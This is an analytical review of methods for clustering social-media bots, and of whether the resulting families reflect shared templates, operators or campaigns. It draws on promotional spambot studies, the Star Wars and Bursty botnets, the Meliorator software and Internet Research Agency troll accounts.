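| Duplicators with URLs, Content Multipliers | 167 and 282 | 167 | 0.372 | 0.59 |

The last column is calculated from the same counts and is easier to interpret because it runs from 0 to 1. Every mutation that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded among the Duplicators also occurs among the Content Multipliers, though they take the low ratio in the second row as a sign of distinct evolutionary paths.

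A fair test would calculate the pairwise overlap for bots in different families. Even this test would be partly circular, because bots with similar numbers of blocks are likely to gain and lose many of the same blocks.

### The missing 2,227 accounts

The four families contain only 388 of the study's 2,615 accounts, leaving out about 85%. Neither the paper Alzahrani and colleagues posted in December 2025 nor their companion paper on the same accounts, *Bots Don't Sit Still*, explains why. Both draw on Alzahrani's thesis, *Understanding and Predicting the Behavioural Evolution of Promotional Spambots on Social Media* (2025), which is the natural place to look for an explanation.

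What the families represent depends on why the researchers left accounts out. If they clustered a random sample to save computing time, the families may represent the whole dataset fairly well. If they excluded bots with short histories, the families describe only the more active ones. Average linkage can also put unusual accounts in tiny clusters. If the researchers discarded those, the four families would look tidy largely because the accounts that didn't fit had been removed.

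The dataset itself is a mixture of earlier collections. In *Bots Don't Sit Still*, Alzahrani and colleagues list ten, grouped here by what the bots did or how researchers found them:

| Source | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters of the Talnts app | 694 | 104,813 | 151 |
| Spammers from an earlier study | 565 | 350,512 | 620 |
| Purchased fake followers | 560 | 155,974 | 279 |
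| Job spammers (two collections) | 331 | 316,691 | 957 |
| Accounts that followed decoys | 205 | 535,155 | 2,611 |
| Amazon advertisers | 151 | 1,084,711 | 7,184 |
| Three other collections | 109 | 250,816 | 2,301 |

Alzahrani and colleagues say they collected at most the latest 3,200 tweets from each account. The Amazon advertisers average more than twice that, so either the limit didn't apply to them or one of the figures is wrong. These 151 accounts supply 39% of all the tweets. Cosine distance prevents their volume from dominating the clustering, but the researchers describe each family by adding up the letters in all its members' posts. A few prolific bots could therefore determine how a whole family appears.

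The limit also means that the histories cover very different periods. 3,200 tweets span 32 days for a bot that tweets 100 times a day, and almost nine years for one that tweets once a day. Alzahrani and colleagues divide each history into a beginning, a middle and an end to study how families develop, but the busier bot's "beginning" is only roughly the first ten days of its last month on record.

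Labels can also go out of date. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) warns that accounts may leave a botnet, and advises researchers who collect newer data to check that the accounts still behave as labelled. The accounts that followed decoys did so in 2009 and 2010, but the tweets collected from them run to 2021. Some of these tweet histories may mostly record what an account did after it stopped being a spambot.

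### How collecting bots can create clusters

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, studied the datasets used to train and test bot detectors. On the Cresci collection, the best detector was a deep neural network with nearly perfect results, but Hays and colleagues found two rules, each a single yes-or-no test, that each reached 98% accuracy. One of them worked because the human accounts came from research on using Twitter to monitor natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake".

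Hays and colleagues found that detectors trained on some of the datasets performed poorly on the others, which suggests that the datasets don't represent bots in general. They also found that, among bots of a single type, simple rules could identify which dataset a bot came from.

This last result is the most worrying for anyone who clusters pooled datasets, because the clusters may simply reproduce the datasets. This happened in Davis's seven-cluster solution, where each of the three social spambot groups had a cluster almost to itself. The promotional-bot study includes two of those groups. Its seven-letter code ignores topics, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the code has separate letters for hashtags and links. The Talnts promoters used a particular hashtag, and the Amazon advertisers posted product links.

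The collection period can also affect the clusters. In *Bots Don't Sit Still*, Alzahrani and colleagues report that bots first active between 2009 and 2012 posted almost no videos. A family that uses many videos may therefore consist partly of bots from later years, whatever they promoted.

Alzahrani and colleagues don't report how many members of each family came from each source, which would help to settle this. If nearly all the Duplicators with URLs were job spammers, the family might reflect only one campaign's habits. If they came in similar proportions from all the sources, the family would more plausibly be a common type of behaviour.

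### What a silhouette of 0.245 means

Sun and colleagues' 18 types of Reddit bot have an average silhouette of 0.245, well below the 0.62 for the 100 evenly spread accounts. This doesn't make the Reddit types less real than the link avoiders and link posters, because the bots differ in 23 features and the 100 accounts in only one. Mazza and colleagues note that as the number of features grows, the distances from an account to its nearest and furthest neighbours become more alike. This makes high silhouettes harder to get. A score of 0.245 might be much better than random data with 23 features would produce, but that comparison still has to be run.

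The score shows that the types are not sharply separated. An account with a silhouette of 0.245 is about three-quarters as far from its own cluster's members, on average, as from those of the nearest other cluster. Many bots could probably change type if the researchers adjusted a feature. The score is also an average, so some types may be clearly separate and others hardly distinguishable from their neighbours.

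Sun and colleagues also tried k-means and obtained a similar number of clusters with similar general composition. This is useful evidence that the types don't depend on the details of one algorithm. But both algorithms ran on the same accounts, features and scaling, so any distortion from these would affect both results. Two algorithms can also produce the same boundary where the data has none. K-means would divide the 100 accounts in the middle, just as the analyst did.

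In another check, Sun and colleagues clustered the bots by behavioural features alone and by linguistic features alone, and found no further structure they could interpret. This supports using the features together, but it doesn't show that the same 18 types would reappear with different features.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-vote minimum biases the sample towards long-lived, active and benevolent bots, since covert ones may delete their accounts before they reach it. The rule may also help explain the finding that no type had disappeared by 2026. A kind of bot that existed for only a few weeks would rarely have gathered enough votes, so the analysis would have missed its disappearance. Repeating the analysis with thresholds of five and 20 votes would give some idea of how much the rule matters.

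### High purity with the wrong labels

Unlike a silhouette score, an external check compares the clusters with labels that the clustering didn't use. Mazza and colleagues did this for their humans, bots and trolls, and measured purity:

purity = (sum over clusters of the number of accounts with the cluster's most common label) / (total number of accounts)

The best result was 0.9, so about nine in ten accounts had the same label as most of their cluster. Putting every account in a single cluster would have scored only 0.36, because the largest category, bots, makes up 36% of the accounts. An account's behaviour is clearly related to what kind of account it is.

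However, this figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 1 if every account has its own cluster. Mazza and colleagues recognised this and varied the minimum cluster size from 3 to 893 accounts, but 0.9 is still the best result from many combinations of settings. The labels also weren't fully independent of similarity. Of the 32,742 bots, 18,508 came from a study of stock-market discussions whose researchers had identified bots by their similar timelines. A method that groups similar accounts has an advantage with such bots.

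Even a perfect purity score wouldn't show whether the clusters match families within the bots. If 60 Amazon advertisers and 40 job spammers are all labelled "bot", a single cluster of all 100 has a purity of 1. Separate clusters for advertisers and spammers also have a purity of 1, and so do two clusters that the analyst fills by tossing a coin. Purity against these labels therefore can't help an analyst choose between two promotional families and four. That choice would require labels that distinguish the families, such as the script each bot ran.

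Mazza and colleagues found that accounts from the same dataset did not necessarily have similar features. This is some reassurance for studies that pool datasets, because it suggests that a common source doesn't always produce a cluster.

### Tests that would help

Resampling is probably the easiest test to add. Researchers can repeatedly draw, say, 80% of the accounts, cluster them again, and compare each original family with its closest match by Jaccard similarity. If a sample includes 50 Content Multipliers, and the closest new cluster contains 40 of them and 10 other accounts, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. A family that often scores much lower depends heavily on which accounts were collected.

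Researchers can make the same comparison by changing the method instead of the sample. For the promotional bots, they could try another linkage, give less weight to common blocks, or remove one letter at a time. Sentiment would be a good first letter to remove, since software often misjudges tone. Without it, the 648 possible blocks shrink to 216. If the same four families still appear, the measurement of tone can't have created them. Alzahrani and colleagues leave checks on their similarity measure and thresholds to future work. They also suggest cutting every history to the same number of posts, which would show how much the unequal lengths affect the families.

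Stable clusters can still be artificial. K-means divides an even range near the middle, so it would split the evenly spread accounts at about the same place in sample after sample. Researchers therefore need to compare their results with data that have no groups. A common method is to shuffle each feature's values among the accounts, which preserves the range of values but breaks the feature's links with the others. If the shuffled Reddit data also scored around 0.245 with 18 clusters, the score would not be evidence for the types.

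However, shuffling can make the real data seem clustered when they aren't. Suppose accounts that post more links also use more hashtags, in a smooth progression without groups. Shuffling breaks this correlation and spreads the accounts out, which makes them harder to divide neatly, so the real data will score higher even though they contain no clusters. A better comparison would generate artificial accounts from a single continuous distribution with the same correlations as the real ones. For Reddit, if each post has one topic, the topic shares of each artificial account would also have to total no more than 100%.

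Finally, researchers can repeat the clustering on a new period, but because behaviour changes, families found in earlier bots might not appear in later ones even if the method worked perfectly. Alzahrani and colleagues examined 153 pairs of features, such as links and hashtags, and found at least a moderate correlation in 52 pairs among bots that first appeared in 2009–2012, but in 128 among those that first appeared in 2017–2020. Some of the increase may come from the mix of sources, since different collections cover different years.

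To tell whether the bots changed or the method is unreliable, researchers could first split each account's posts from one period into odd- and even-numbered posts, then cluster the accounts separately using each half. The bots did the same things in both halves, so any disagreement between the clusters must come from the method or from having too few posts. If the halves agree closely but the families differ between periods, the bots have probably changed.

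## Do members of a family share a template or an operator?

A family that passed all those tests would be a real group, but its members might still share only their behaviour. To find out what produces such a group, researchers can start with accounts that almost certainly belong to one botnet and test whether they resemble one another more than they resemble other bots.

### The Star Wars botnet

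Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, found a suitable case by accident. In early 2015 they drew a random 1% of Twitter's user ID numbers, kept about six million English-speaking users, and plotted 20 million location-tagged tweets on a map. Most of the tweets came from places where people live, but some were spread thinly and evenly across two rectangles, one over North America and one over Europe, including seas and deserts.

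The tweets from these empty places came from 3,244 accounts. They posted fragments of at least 11 Star Wars novels, often cut off mid-word and sometimes with a hash sign before a random word. None of the accounts had posted more than 11 tweets, and all of the accounts used Twitter's Windows Phone app, the source of only 0.02% of tweets in the random sample.

To find the rest of the botnet, Echeverria and Zhou collected 14 million English-speaking accounts whose IDs fell in the same narrow range as the first 3,244. They removed accounts that used another app or had too many tweets, followers or friends. A text classifier then identified 356,957 of the remaining accounts as bots.

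This procedure guarantees some of the similarities. All the bots use Windows Phone because the researchers discarded every account that didn't. Their creation dates are close together because the search covered only one range of IDs. Twitter assigned IDs roughly in order, and this range corresponds to accounts created between 20 June and 14 July 2013. The search would have missed any bots created with the same script in 2014. However, the original random sample covered all IDs, so the concentration in one range was a finding about the first 3,244 accounts, not a result of the search method.

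The locations are better evidence, because neither the filters nor the classifier used them. Of the 356,957 bots, 97.7% had posted at least one location-tagged tweet, compared with 3.4% of random users. The bots' 1.2 million tagged tweets were split evenly between the two rectangles, and only 38 fell outside them. These figures suggest a script that tagged half of the tweets, chose a continent at random for each one, and then picked a latitude and longitude within fixed limits. Unrelated programmers would be unlikely to choose the same two rectangles, so this is about as strong as behavioural evidence for a shared template can be.

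The evidence for a shared operator is less direct, since two people running the same script would produce the same map. But 91% of the follower links to these bots came from other Star Wars bots, and separate buyers of a script would have little reason to make their accounts follow each other's. All the accounts were also created within 25 days, so a single creator is likely. That creator could still have sold the accounts in lots.

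### Half a million bots that stopped after two minutes

The Star Wars bots were also unusual in tweeting only in the first few minutes after they were created. Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, searched for other accounts that had tweeted at least three times in their first hour and never again. They found a much larger concentration among accounts created in February and March 2012. More than 500,000 had IDs in the right range, posted only through Twitter's mobile website, and tweeted mostly links and mentions. Nearly all stopped tweeting within two minutes.

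Most of the methods described so far would have missed this botnet. The average bot posted 4.7 tweets, so its digital DNA would be a string of about five letters. A co-action network based on shared links would have connected almost none of the accounts, because over 99.9% of the links were unique.

The researchers found the accounts' common purpose only when they followed the links to their destinations. About 1.18 million of the links used the shortening service TinyURL, and 99.9% of those led to either a page that TinyURL had blocked or a known phishing site. The vast majority of all the links belonged to one of two spam campaigns. Destinations weren't part of the definition of a Bursty bot, so the shared destinations are independent evidence that the accounts belonged together.

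Echeverria and colleagues consider central control almost certain and report that they traced an alleged botmaster. That tracing matters because the posts alone don't prove central control. Two campaigns could be the work of one operator with two jobs, or of two spammers who bought accounts from the same supplier.

### Leaving one botnet out

These botnets show that accounts from one template can look very much alike. Their likeness is evidence of a shared template only if they also look less like other bots. In *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) devised a test that bears on this, although their aim was to find out how well bot detectors work on new botnets.

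They gathered more than 1.5 million bots from some 20 sources, including the Star Wars and Bursty botnets and the groups in the Cresci collection. In the balanced version of the test, they took 500 accounts from each of the larger sources and as many ordinary users in total. They described each account by 30 features of its profile and tweets, and trained a classifier to separate bots from users. They then removed one source from the training data, retrained the classifier, and counted how many of that source's bots it still detected. They did this 100 times for each source with fresh random samples.

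The classifier's accuracy averaged 94% when the training data included every source, but 58% on sources left out of the training data. On one group of bots it was 0.7%, so the classifier labelled more than 99% of them as human.

Echeverría and colleagues describe that group as retweeters of an Italian politician, but this is probably a mistake. Their table lists it as "Social spambots #2", with 3,320 accounts. In the original collection, Cresci and colleagues use that name for the promoters of the Talnts app, 3,322 of whom were still active when they checked. The politician's retweeters were a separate, much smaller group.

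The 94% may be the classifier's overall accuracy on bots and humans together. The paper presents it as accuracy on the bots of each source in turn, but the figure hardly varies between sources and nearly equals the overall accuracy. The conclusion still holds, because a further experiment measured the same thing differently. The researchers put a few bots from the missing source back into the training data and tested the classifier on the rest. Averaged over all sources, accuracy rose from about 58% with no examples to about 92% with 256.

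The sources differed greatly in how many examples the classifier needed:

| Source of the bots | No examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars botnet | 59.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Probably the Talnts promoters | 0.8% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Job-offer spammers | 4.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Spammers from an earlier study | 1.7% | 25.7% | 81.6% |
| Accounts with about 100,000 followers that people judged to be bots | 64.2% | 70.1% | 95.3% |
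| Accounts that interacted with decoys | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.3% |

In the top three rows, each source is a single botnet or a group of accounts doing one narrow job, and 16 examples were enough to find most of the others. Researchers assembled the remaining sources by looking for suspicious accounts of any kind. A decoy attracts bots from many operators, so 256 examples are little help in identifying the next one. We would expect this difference if bots in the top rows came from shared templates and those in the decoy collection didn't.

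The classifier, however, identified 98% of the Bursty botnet's accounts without being trained on any of them. This was probably because its training data included the Star Wars bots, which also tweeted for a few minutes and then stopped. Yet the two botnets used different apps, posted entirely different material and were created more than a year apart. So a classifier can identify nearly all of a botnet's accounts without being trained on any from the same template.

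### What the classifier may have learned instead

One of the 30 features was the user ID. The Star Wars bots' IDs all lie between 1.5 and 1.6 billion, about 2% of the range then available. A classifier built from decision trees can isolate that range with two threshold tests, and would need only a handful of examples to find it. Some of the rapid learning in the table may therefore be due to the accounts being created in one batch rather than behaving alike.

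Batch creation is still useful evidence, since accounts made in the same few weeks for the same job may well have the same maker. But it only concerns registration and doesn't show that an operator's accounts post in a recognisable way. Rerunning the test without the user ID would be a simple way to separate these explanations. The other profile features, such as the lengths of the username and self-description, would also be worth removing.

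Hays and colleagues found that simple rules can identify a bot's source dataset, so the way researchers collected the bots is also a rival explanation. The job-offer spammers might have been easy to learn because they were a botnet, or because somebody had gathered accounts that posted job offers.

Even without these complications, the test couldn't distinguish a shared template from a shared operator. Suppose ten strangers buy the same script and each runs 50 accounts with it. A classifier trained on 16 of the 500 accounts would probably find the rest, just as it would if one person ran them all. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to train on one buyer's accounts and test on another's, and they would need to know which buyer ran each account.

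Detectors still perform poorly on unfamiliar bots. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this with a detector trained on 13 datasets and tested on two later ones. A language model first turns each account's profile and posts into a standard summary. During training, a second network learns to predict which dataset each account came from, and the main model learns to make that prediction harder. Qiao and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier detectors. It deliberately discards whatever distinguishes one dataset's bots from another's, which makes sense for finding bots in general, but somebody looking for shared templates would want to keep that information.

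### Spelling mistakes and source labels

Small accidental details can be stronger evidence of a link between accounts than general habits. *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* examined 720 million tweets, most of them from Greek-speaking users, and found 1,850 accounts that repeatedly posted nearly the same text as another account within about ten minutes. One group of accounts, all created on the same date, had the names of Greek universities, matching profile pictures and links to websites built from one template. Accounts in another group had names that combined a football team's name with the word "bets". They posted almost identical tweets, including the same spelling mistakes, and linked to the same website.

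A shared spelling mistake is good evidence of copying, because two people are unlikely to make it independently in the same sentence, but it doesn't show who did the copying. Anyone can paste a rival's tweet, including its mistakes, and a script that steals text from other accounts would do so routinely. The shared website is therefore a better clue to the operator, or at least to whoever profits.

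The most revealing case involved 19 accounts that their operators had disguised with women's names and stock photographs of young women. Twitter labelled each tweet with the app that sent it, though most readers never saw the label. The operators had overlooked it, and on 272,000 of the accounts' tweets it linked to the one website the accounts promoted.

Many of the other copied tweets came through public services such as IFTTT and Hootsuite, which let anybody schedule or automate posts. Accounts that share a private app very probably share an operator, but unrelated people may use the same public service, so its label is weaker evidence of a shared operator.

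### Do promotional bots in a family change together?

None of this evidence concerns families found by clustering. Alzahrani and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about those, arguing that members of their four families of promotional bots change in similar ways over time. If that were true, it would suggest that each family has a common cause. For example, an operator who updates a script changes all the accounts that run it.

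The researchers first divided each bot's history into three equal parts and tracked the most common blocks. TUMKZDL, a plain tweet with a link and repeated text, became steadily more frequent among the Duplicators with URLs. Among the Content Multipliers, it became less frequent and then levelled off. These trends are averages over whole families, so a few very active members could account for them, and they don't show that individual bots changed together.

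To look at individual bots, the researchers borrowed multiple sequence alignment from biology. An alignment program takes several strings and inserts gaps so that similar stretches line up. Here is how two short histories might look:

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot 1 | TUMKZDL | TXMKZQL | TUMKZQL |
| Bot 2 | TUMKZDL | (gap) | TUMKZQP |

The researchers then compared every pair of bots in a family, position by position, and classified the differences as "mutations":

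| Mutation | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|
| Insertion | One bot has a block that it hasn't used before, and the other has a gap |
| Deletion | One bot has a gap where the other has a block that both used earlier |
| Substitution | The two blocks differ in one letter |
| Alteration | Several letters differ, but at least half match and one of the bots has used the block before |

Another category, "identity", covers blocks that recur at different positions. In the example, the second position is an insertion, and at the third, a positive tone replaces a neutral one.

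Biologists can read such differences as changes because the species they compare descend from a common ancestor. If two related animals differ by one letter in a gene, the letter changed in at least one of their lines of descent. Nobody has shown that two bots in a family have a common ancestor. The substitution in the example shows that Bot 2's post was more cheerful than Bot 1's, but it might be that neither bot ever changed its tone.

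Alzahrani and colleagues report that deletions made up 54% of mutations on average, substitutions 34%, insertions 7% and alterations 5.5%. They conclude that bots adapt mainly by dropping or adjusting existing behaviour. But before aligning the histories, they added gaps to the end of each shorter one to match the longest in its group. If one bot stopped after 500 posts and another continued to 800, the shorter history has gaps opposite the last 300 posts. The method can count a deletion wherever those 300 posts repeat a block that both bots had used earlier. The researchers reduced this problem by grouping bots with histories of similar length, but some of the deletions probably mean only that one bot posted less than another.

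The gaps can also fall inside a block. The researchers still read the aligned strings seven letters at a time, so a one-letter gap could make the groups after it contain letters from two posts.

### Sharing a mutation

Alzahrani and colleagues compared families with a more suitable method. They dropped the alignment and recorded when a block first appears in a bot's own history, changes by one letter, or disappears.

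These are real changes within an account, but every block has a first appearance, and every block that a bot abandons has a last one. A bot's list of mutations is therefore little more than a list of its blocks, and members of a family would share mutations even if each had changed independently.

Even with this advantage, bots in the same family often share few mutations. Among the Duplicators with URLs, 39% of the pairs compared had no mutation in common, and among the Unique Tweeters 30% had none. The median overlap was only 0.14 and 0.13 respectively, on a scale where 1 means that two bots have the same mutations. If an operator updated one script for a whole family, its bots' mutations would be much more alike.

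Sharing between families, however, was extensive. The reported ratios range from 0.37 to 0.45, on a measure that can't exceed 0.5. Even the pair with the lowest ratio, the Duplicators and the Content Multipliers, shares as much as it can, since all the Duplicators' mutations also occur in the Content Multipliers. In each of the other five pairs, at least 92% of the smaller family's mutations also occur in the other family.

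### Predicting the next change

If changes spread from bot to bot, an analyst who sees one bot change might predict which others will follow. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this on the ten bots in each family that were, on average, most similar to the rest, and on the ten that were least similar. They describe a transfer as a mutation that appears in one bot and then in another, at the same position or a later one.

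The scores, however, come from a simpler count. For each pair of bots, let TP be the mutations that both show, FP those that only the target shows, and FN those that only the source shows. The F1 score is then:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

This formula measures how far two sets overlap, and the order of events doesn't enter into it. The results were:

| Family | F1, ten closest bots | F1, ten most distant bots |
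|---|---|---|
| Unique Tweeters | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Duplicators with URLs | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Content Multipliers | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Informed Contributors | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The Content Multipliers' 0.97 is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because the researchers measured closeness by comparing the bots' blocks and then counted mutations in the same blocks. Suppose one bot tweeted repeated text in 2010, first with links and later without, and an unrelated bot did the same in 2018. Their block counts are similar, so they are close, and they gain the same blocks in the same order, so they share their mutations. The test would count this as successful transfer even though nothing had passed between the bots.

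Dates wouldn't rule this out, because the method measures time by a post's position in the account's history. If the 2018 bot had switched at its 50th tweet and the 2010 bot at its 200th, the method would count the 2010 bot as an imitator of the 2018 bot.

The ten closest Content Multipliers produced about 6.1 million cases and the ten most distant about 165,000, although both groups have the same number of pairs. The closest bots may have had longer or more repetitive histories. In the other families, where the scores were less extreme, the advantage of closeness is as small as 0.05.

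A fairer test would form the families from the first half of each history and look for changes in the second half, using calendar dates. Researchers could then check whether a change in one bot predicts changes in its family better than in bots from other families active in the same months. As a control, they could shift each bot's history by a random number of weeks. If members of a family still seemed to change together, the apparent coordination would have nothing to do with timing.

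### Santa Claus as a common cause

For their last piece of evidence, Alzahrani and colleagues tracked ten emojis typical of Christmas, such as Santa and snowmen, and ten typical of Halloween, from five days before each holiday to five days after. Use of the emojis peaked on the holiday itself. Among the Content Multipliers, some bots began several days early and others joined later, and the researchers take this as a sign that the behaviour spread within the family.

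But everyone has the same calendar, so a toy shop may start its Christmas advertising on 20 December and a bakery on the 23rd without either noticing the other. Any set of accounts that start on different days can be arranged in a sequence, so the sequence alone isn't evidence that the behaviour spread from one account to another. It would be more persuasive if the same bots led every year, or if the followers used the leader's particular emojis and ignored equally festive ones.

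The small number of participants is also evidence against a shared template. Across all four families, 27 of the 388 bots used a Christmas emoji in this period, and 22 used a Halloween one. Even among the Content Multipliers, most bots did not use a Christmas emoji. Some accounts may have been inactive at the time, but if an operator had added a seasonal greeting to a family's template, far more of its accounts should have posted it.

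The study does not break down each family by source, which would give more direct evidence about operators. If all the Talnts promoters were in one family, that would suggest the blocks can capture a single operation's way of posting. If they were spread across all four, the families could hardly correspond to operators, however coherent they looked.

### Software that creates several kinds of account

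Researchers usually have to infer a template from what the accounts do, but *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes the software itself. The FBI issued the report in July 2024 with Dutch, Canadian and other American agencies. Affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used the program, Meliorator, to run accounts for invented people on X.

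Meliorator had a control panel called Brigadir and a back end called Taras. One tab of the panel held "souls", the false identities. The user chose some characteristics, and the software filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a biography. Another tab held "thoughts", scripted actions such as liking, sharing or commenting, which the user could assign to one soul or to a group of them. In this report's terms, a soul's settings are a template for an account's identity, and a thought is a template for its actions.

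The advisory describes three types of account:

- Posting accounts had full profiles, with AI-generated photographs and a stated political outlook. They were the most active and spread most of the material.
- Liking accounts had little more than a username. They posted hardly anything of their own and liked what others had shared.
- Amplifying accounts used personal details that a web crawler had collected, which made them the most convincing. They built up followers and repeated disinformation from bots and other users.

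An account kept its type for life. The agencies published no record of what each account did, so nobody can cluster them from the advisory, but the description is detailed enough to predict roughly what different methods would find:

| What the method compares | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Form of each post (the seven-letter code) | Posting and amplifying accounts in separate families, and liking accounts mostly absent because a like isn't a post |
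| Subject matter | Further divisions by country and politics, since the software fitted messages to each persona |
| Items that several accounts share | Groups of accounts that received the same scripted action, whatever their type |
| IP addresses | At most some groups by supposed country, since each account connected through a proxy chosen to suit its claimed location |
| Email domains used at registration | Nearly all the accounts together |

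A single program like Meliorator, run by one organisation, would probably produce several behavioural families. These would correspond fairly well to the program's account types, which are templates, and an analyst would go wrong only by treating each family as a separate operator. Similarly, the Internet Research Agency's accounts fell into three groups although one organisation ran them all. Those groups may have come from a division of labour among staff, whereas Meliorator's designers built the differences into the software to avoid detection.

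According to the FBI, the developers gave every account the same user agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. This was supposed to help hide the bots, but it also gave them a feature in common. Millions of ordinary people can share a user agent string, so a match proves little alone. A match on both that string and an obscure email domain would be a strong reason to group the accounts, but only the platform can see their user agent strings and email addresses.

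The email domains tied the accounts to their makers. The US Justice Department announced on the same day that it had seized two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, and searched 968 accounts under court warrants. The software created an email address for each persona on servers that used these domains. When X sent a verification code to the address, the server read the code and returned it automatically.

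Even here, "the operator" was more than one person. According to the affidavits cited by the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT led the software's development from 2022. In early 2023, an officer of the Russian security service FSB set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees. The officer, the editor and other members all had access to the bot farm. The investigators could establish the template from the code and the common infrastructure from the domains, but to work out which of these people had ordered a particular post, they would need other records, such as the control panel's logs or the users' messages to one another.

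## Does a family correspond to a campaign?

Cao and colleagues called each of SynchroTrap's clusters a campaign, but a family matches a campaign only if all its accounts, and no others, took part. Even when investigators have the software behind a set of accounts, as they did with Meliorator, they have to find out what the operators wanted the accounts to achieve.

Two percentages describe how well a family matches a campaign: the share of the family's accounts that took part in the campaign, and the share of the campaign's accounts that belong to the family. In the invented shoe-sale example, the family had 55 accounts and the campaign had 52, with 30 accounts in both. So 55% of the family's accounts took part in the campaign, and 58% of the campaign's accounts belonged to the family. Both percentages can be far lower in practice.

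### A cryptocurrency scam in three tiers

Wright and Anise (2018), in *Don't @ Me*, describe a botnet of at least 15,000 accounts that promoted fake cryptocurrency giveaways on Twitter. The two researchers, who worked for the security company Duo, began by searching for simple signatures and found about 12,000 scam accounts by the end of June 2018. They then looked at whom the bots followed and who liked their tweets, and found three tiers:

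- Publishers copied the name and picture of a genuine cryptocurrency account and replied to its tweets with a link to the supposed giveaway.
- Hubs were accounts that many publishers followed. Wright and Anise couldn't tell what the hubs contributed. They may have been unconnected accounts that the bots followed to look normal.
- Amplifiers did nothing except like the scam tweets, which made the offers look popular.

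Clustering by posting habits would probably put the publishers in one family and miss the amplifiers, because an account that only likes other accounts' posts has none of its own to compare. Clustering by follows would split even the publishers, because some mostly followed the same hubs while others followed one another in a dense mesh. An analyst with only the follower lists might have reported two botnets.

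The amplifiers liked tweets from both clusters of publishers, which joined the clusters into one network. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a single operation, since somebody who sells likes could serve two competing scammers. The amplifiers' lack of any other activity counts against a general like-seller, who would have had other customers. However, Wright and Anise also used the amplifiers' likes to find more scam bots, which they added to the same botnet. They would therefore have included a rival scammer's bots if the rival had bought likes from these accounts. Stronger evidence would be that both clusters sent their victims' money to the same cryptocurrency wallets.

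The botnet also changed over time. Its later bots replaced letters with unusual Unicode characters, added stray spaces, impersonated celebrities and slightly altered the profile pictures they had copied. A method that groups accounts by exact text would have put the earlier and later bots in different families, even though they ran the same scam.

### The Internet Research Agency's five roles

Division of labour was more elaborate at the Internet Research Agency. Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, started with 3,841 of the agency's Twitter accounts, which a US congressional committee had listed. They kept the ones that tweeted mainly in English between June 2015 and December 2017, and read their tweets to see what each account was doing. They could assign 1,133 accounts to a role:

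| Role | What the accounts did | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | Posed as right-wing populists and supported Donald Trump | 617 | 663,740 |
| Left Troll | Posed as left-wing activists, mainly on race, and attacked Hillary Clinton | 230 | 405,549 |
| News Feed | Posed as local news services and linked to genuine reports | 54 | 567,846 |
| Hashtag Gamer | Played word games based on a hashtag, sometimes with political answers | 110 | 216,895 |
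| Fearmonger | Spread an invented story about contaminated Thanksgiving turkeys | 122 | 10,161 |

People ran many of these accounts, which is why Linvill and Warren call them trolls. Software may have helped with some of the work, for example in the News Feeds, which averaged about 10,500 tweets each. Schneider and colleagues cite Polychronis and Kogan's argument that state-sponsored operations shouldn't be treated as ordinary social bots, partly because they mix human and automated work. The accounts are still a useful test because Twitter had identified their operator independently of any clustering.

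The roles aren't behavioural families, since two people assigned them by reading, and politics was one of the main criteria. Whether a clustering would recover them depends on which features it uses. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of hostile posts in seven influence operations, found that the agency's Right Trolls and Left Trolls had a similar mix of attacks on identity groups and attacks on political opponents (42% and 38% of their hostile posts attacked identity groups). The roles differed much more in whom they attacked. Of the Right Trolls' identity attacks, 61% targeted Muslims and 24% targeted immigrants. A clustering based only on the kind of hostility might therefore merge the two roles, but adding the targets would probably separate them.

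Timing could separate them too. In September 2016, the staff seem to have worked on one role at a time. They started with Hashtag Gamers and turned to Right Trolls on 12 September, then reversed the order two days later. One role was often quiet while the other was busy, so a search for accounts that act within minutes of each other would miss the connection between the two roles.

### Accounts that change families

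The same account can also behave differently at different stages of an operation. According to *Engaging with others*, a later study of the agency's accounts, new trolls replied to many outsiders to introduce themselves. Replies to outsiders made up about 15% of a typical Left or Right Troll's early output but less than 5% after its first 1,000 tweets. The trolls then built up followers with a mix of original tweets and retweets. In September and October 2016, both kinds of troll switched to retweeting outsiders, and these retweets soon made up more than 90% of their posts.

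The accounts did not all reach these stages at the same time. A second batch of Right Trolls first appeared in early 2016 and was still introducing itself that summer, when the older ones had moved past that stage. Clustering that summer's posts might split the Right Trolls into two families, even though they had the same operator, politics and eventual purpose. Comparing every account's first 1,000 tweets, whatever their dates, would reduce this problem.

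Comparing accounts by date has advantages as well, particularly when the subject is text. Kim, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)*, tried to tell the agency's roles apart from individual tweets. Their measure counts the changes needed to turn one tweet into another, with smaller penalties for swapping words of similar meaning. It then increases the distance for tweets posted far apart in time:

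D(i, j) = dist(i, j) × exp(θ |tᵢ − tⱼ|)

If θ were 0.1 per day, ten days between two tweets would multiply their distance by about 2.7. This adjustment accounts for the way the same words can change meaning over time. For example, "#MeToo" was an ordinary phrase until a movement adopted it in October 2017.

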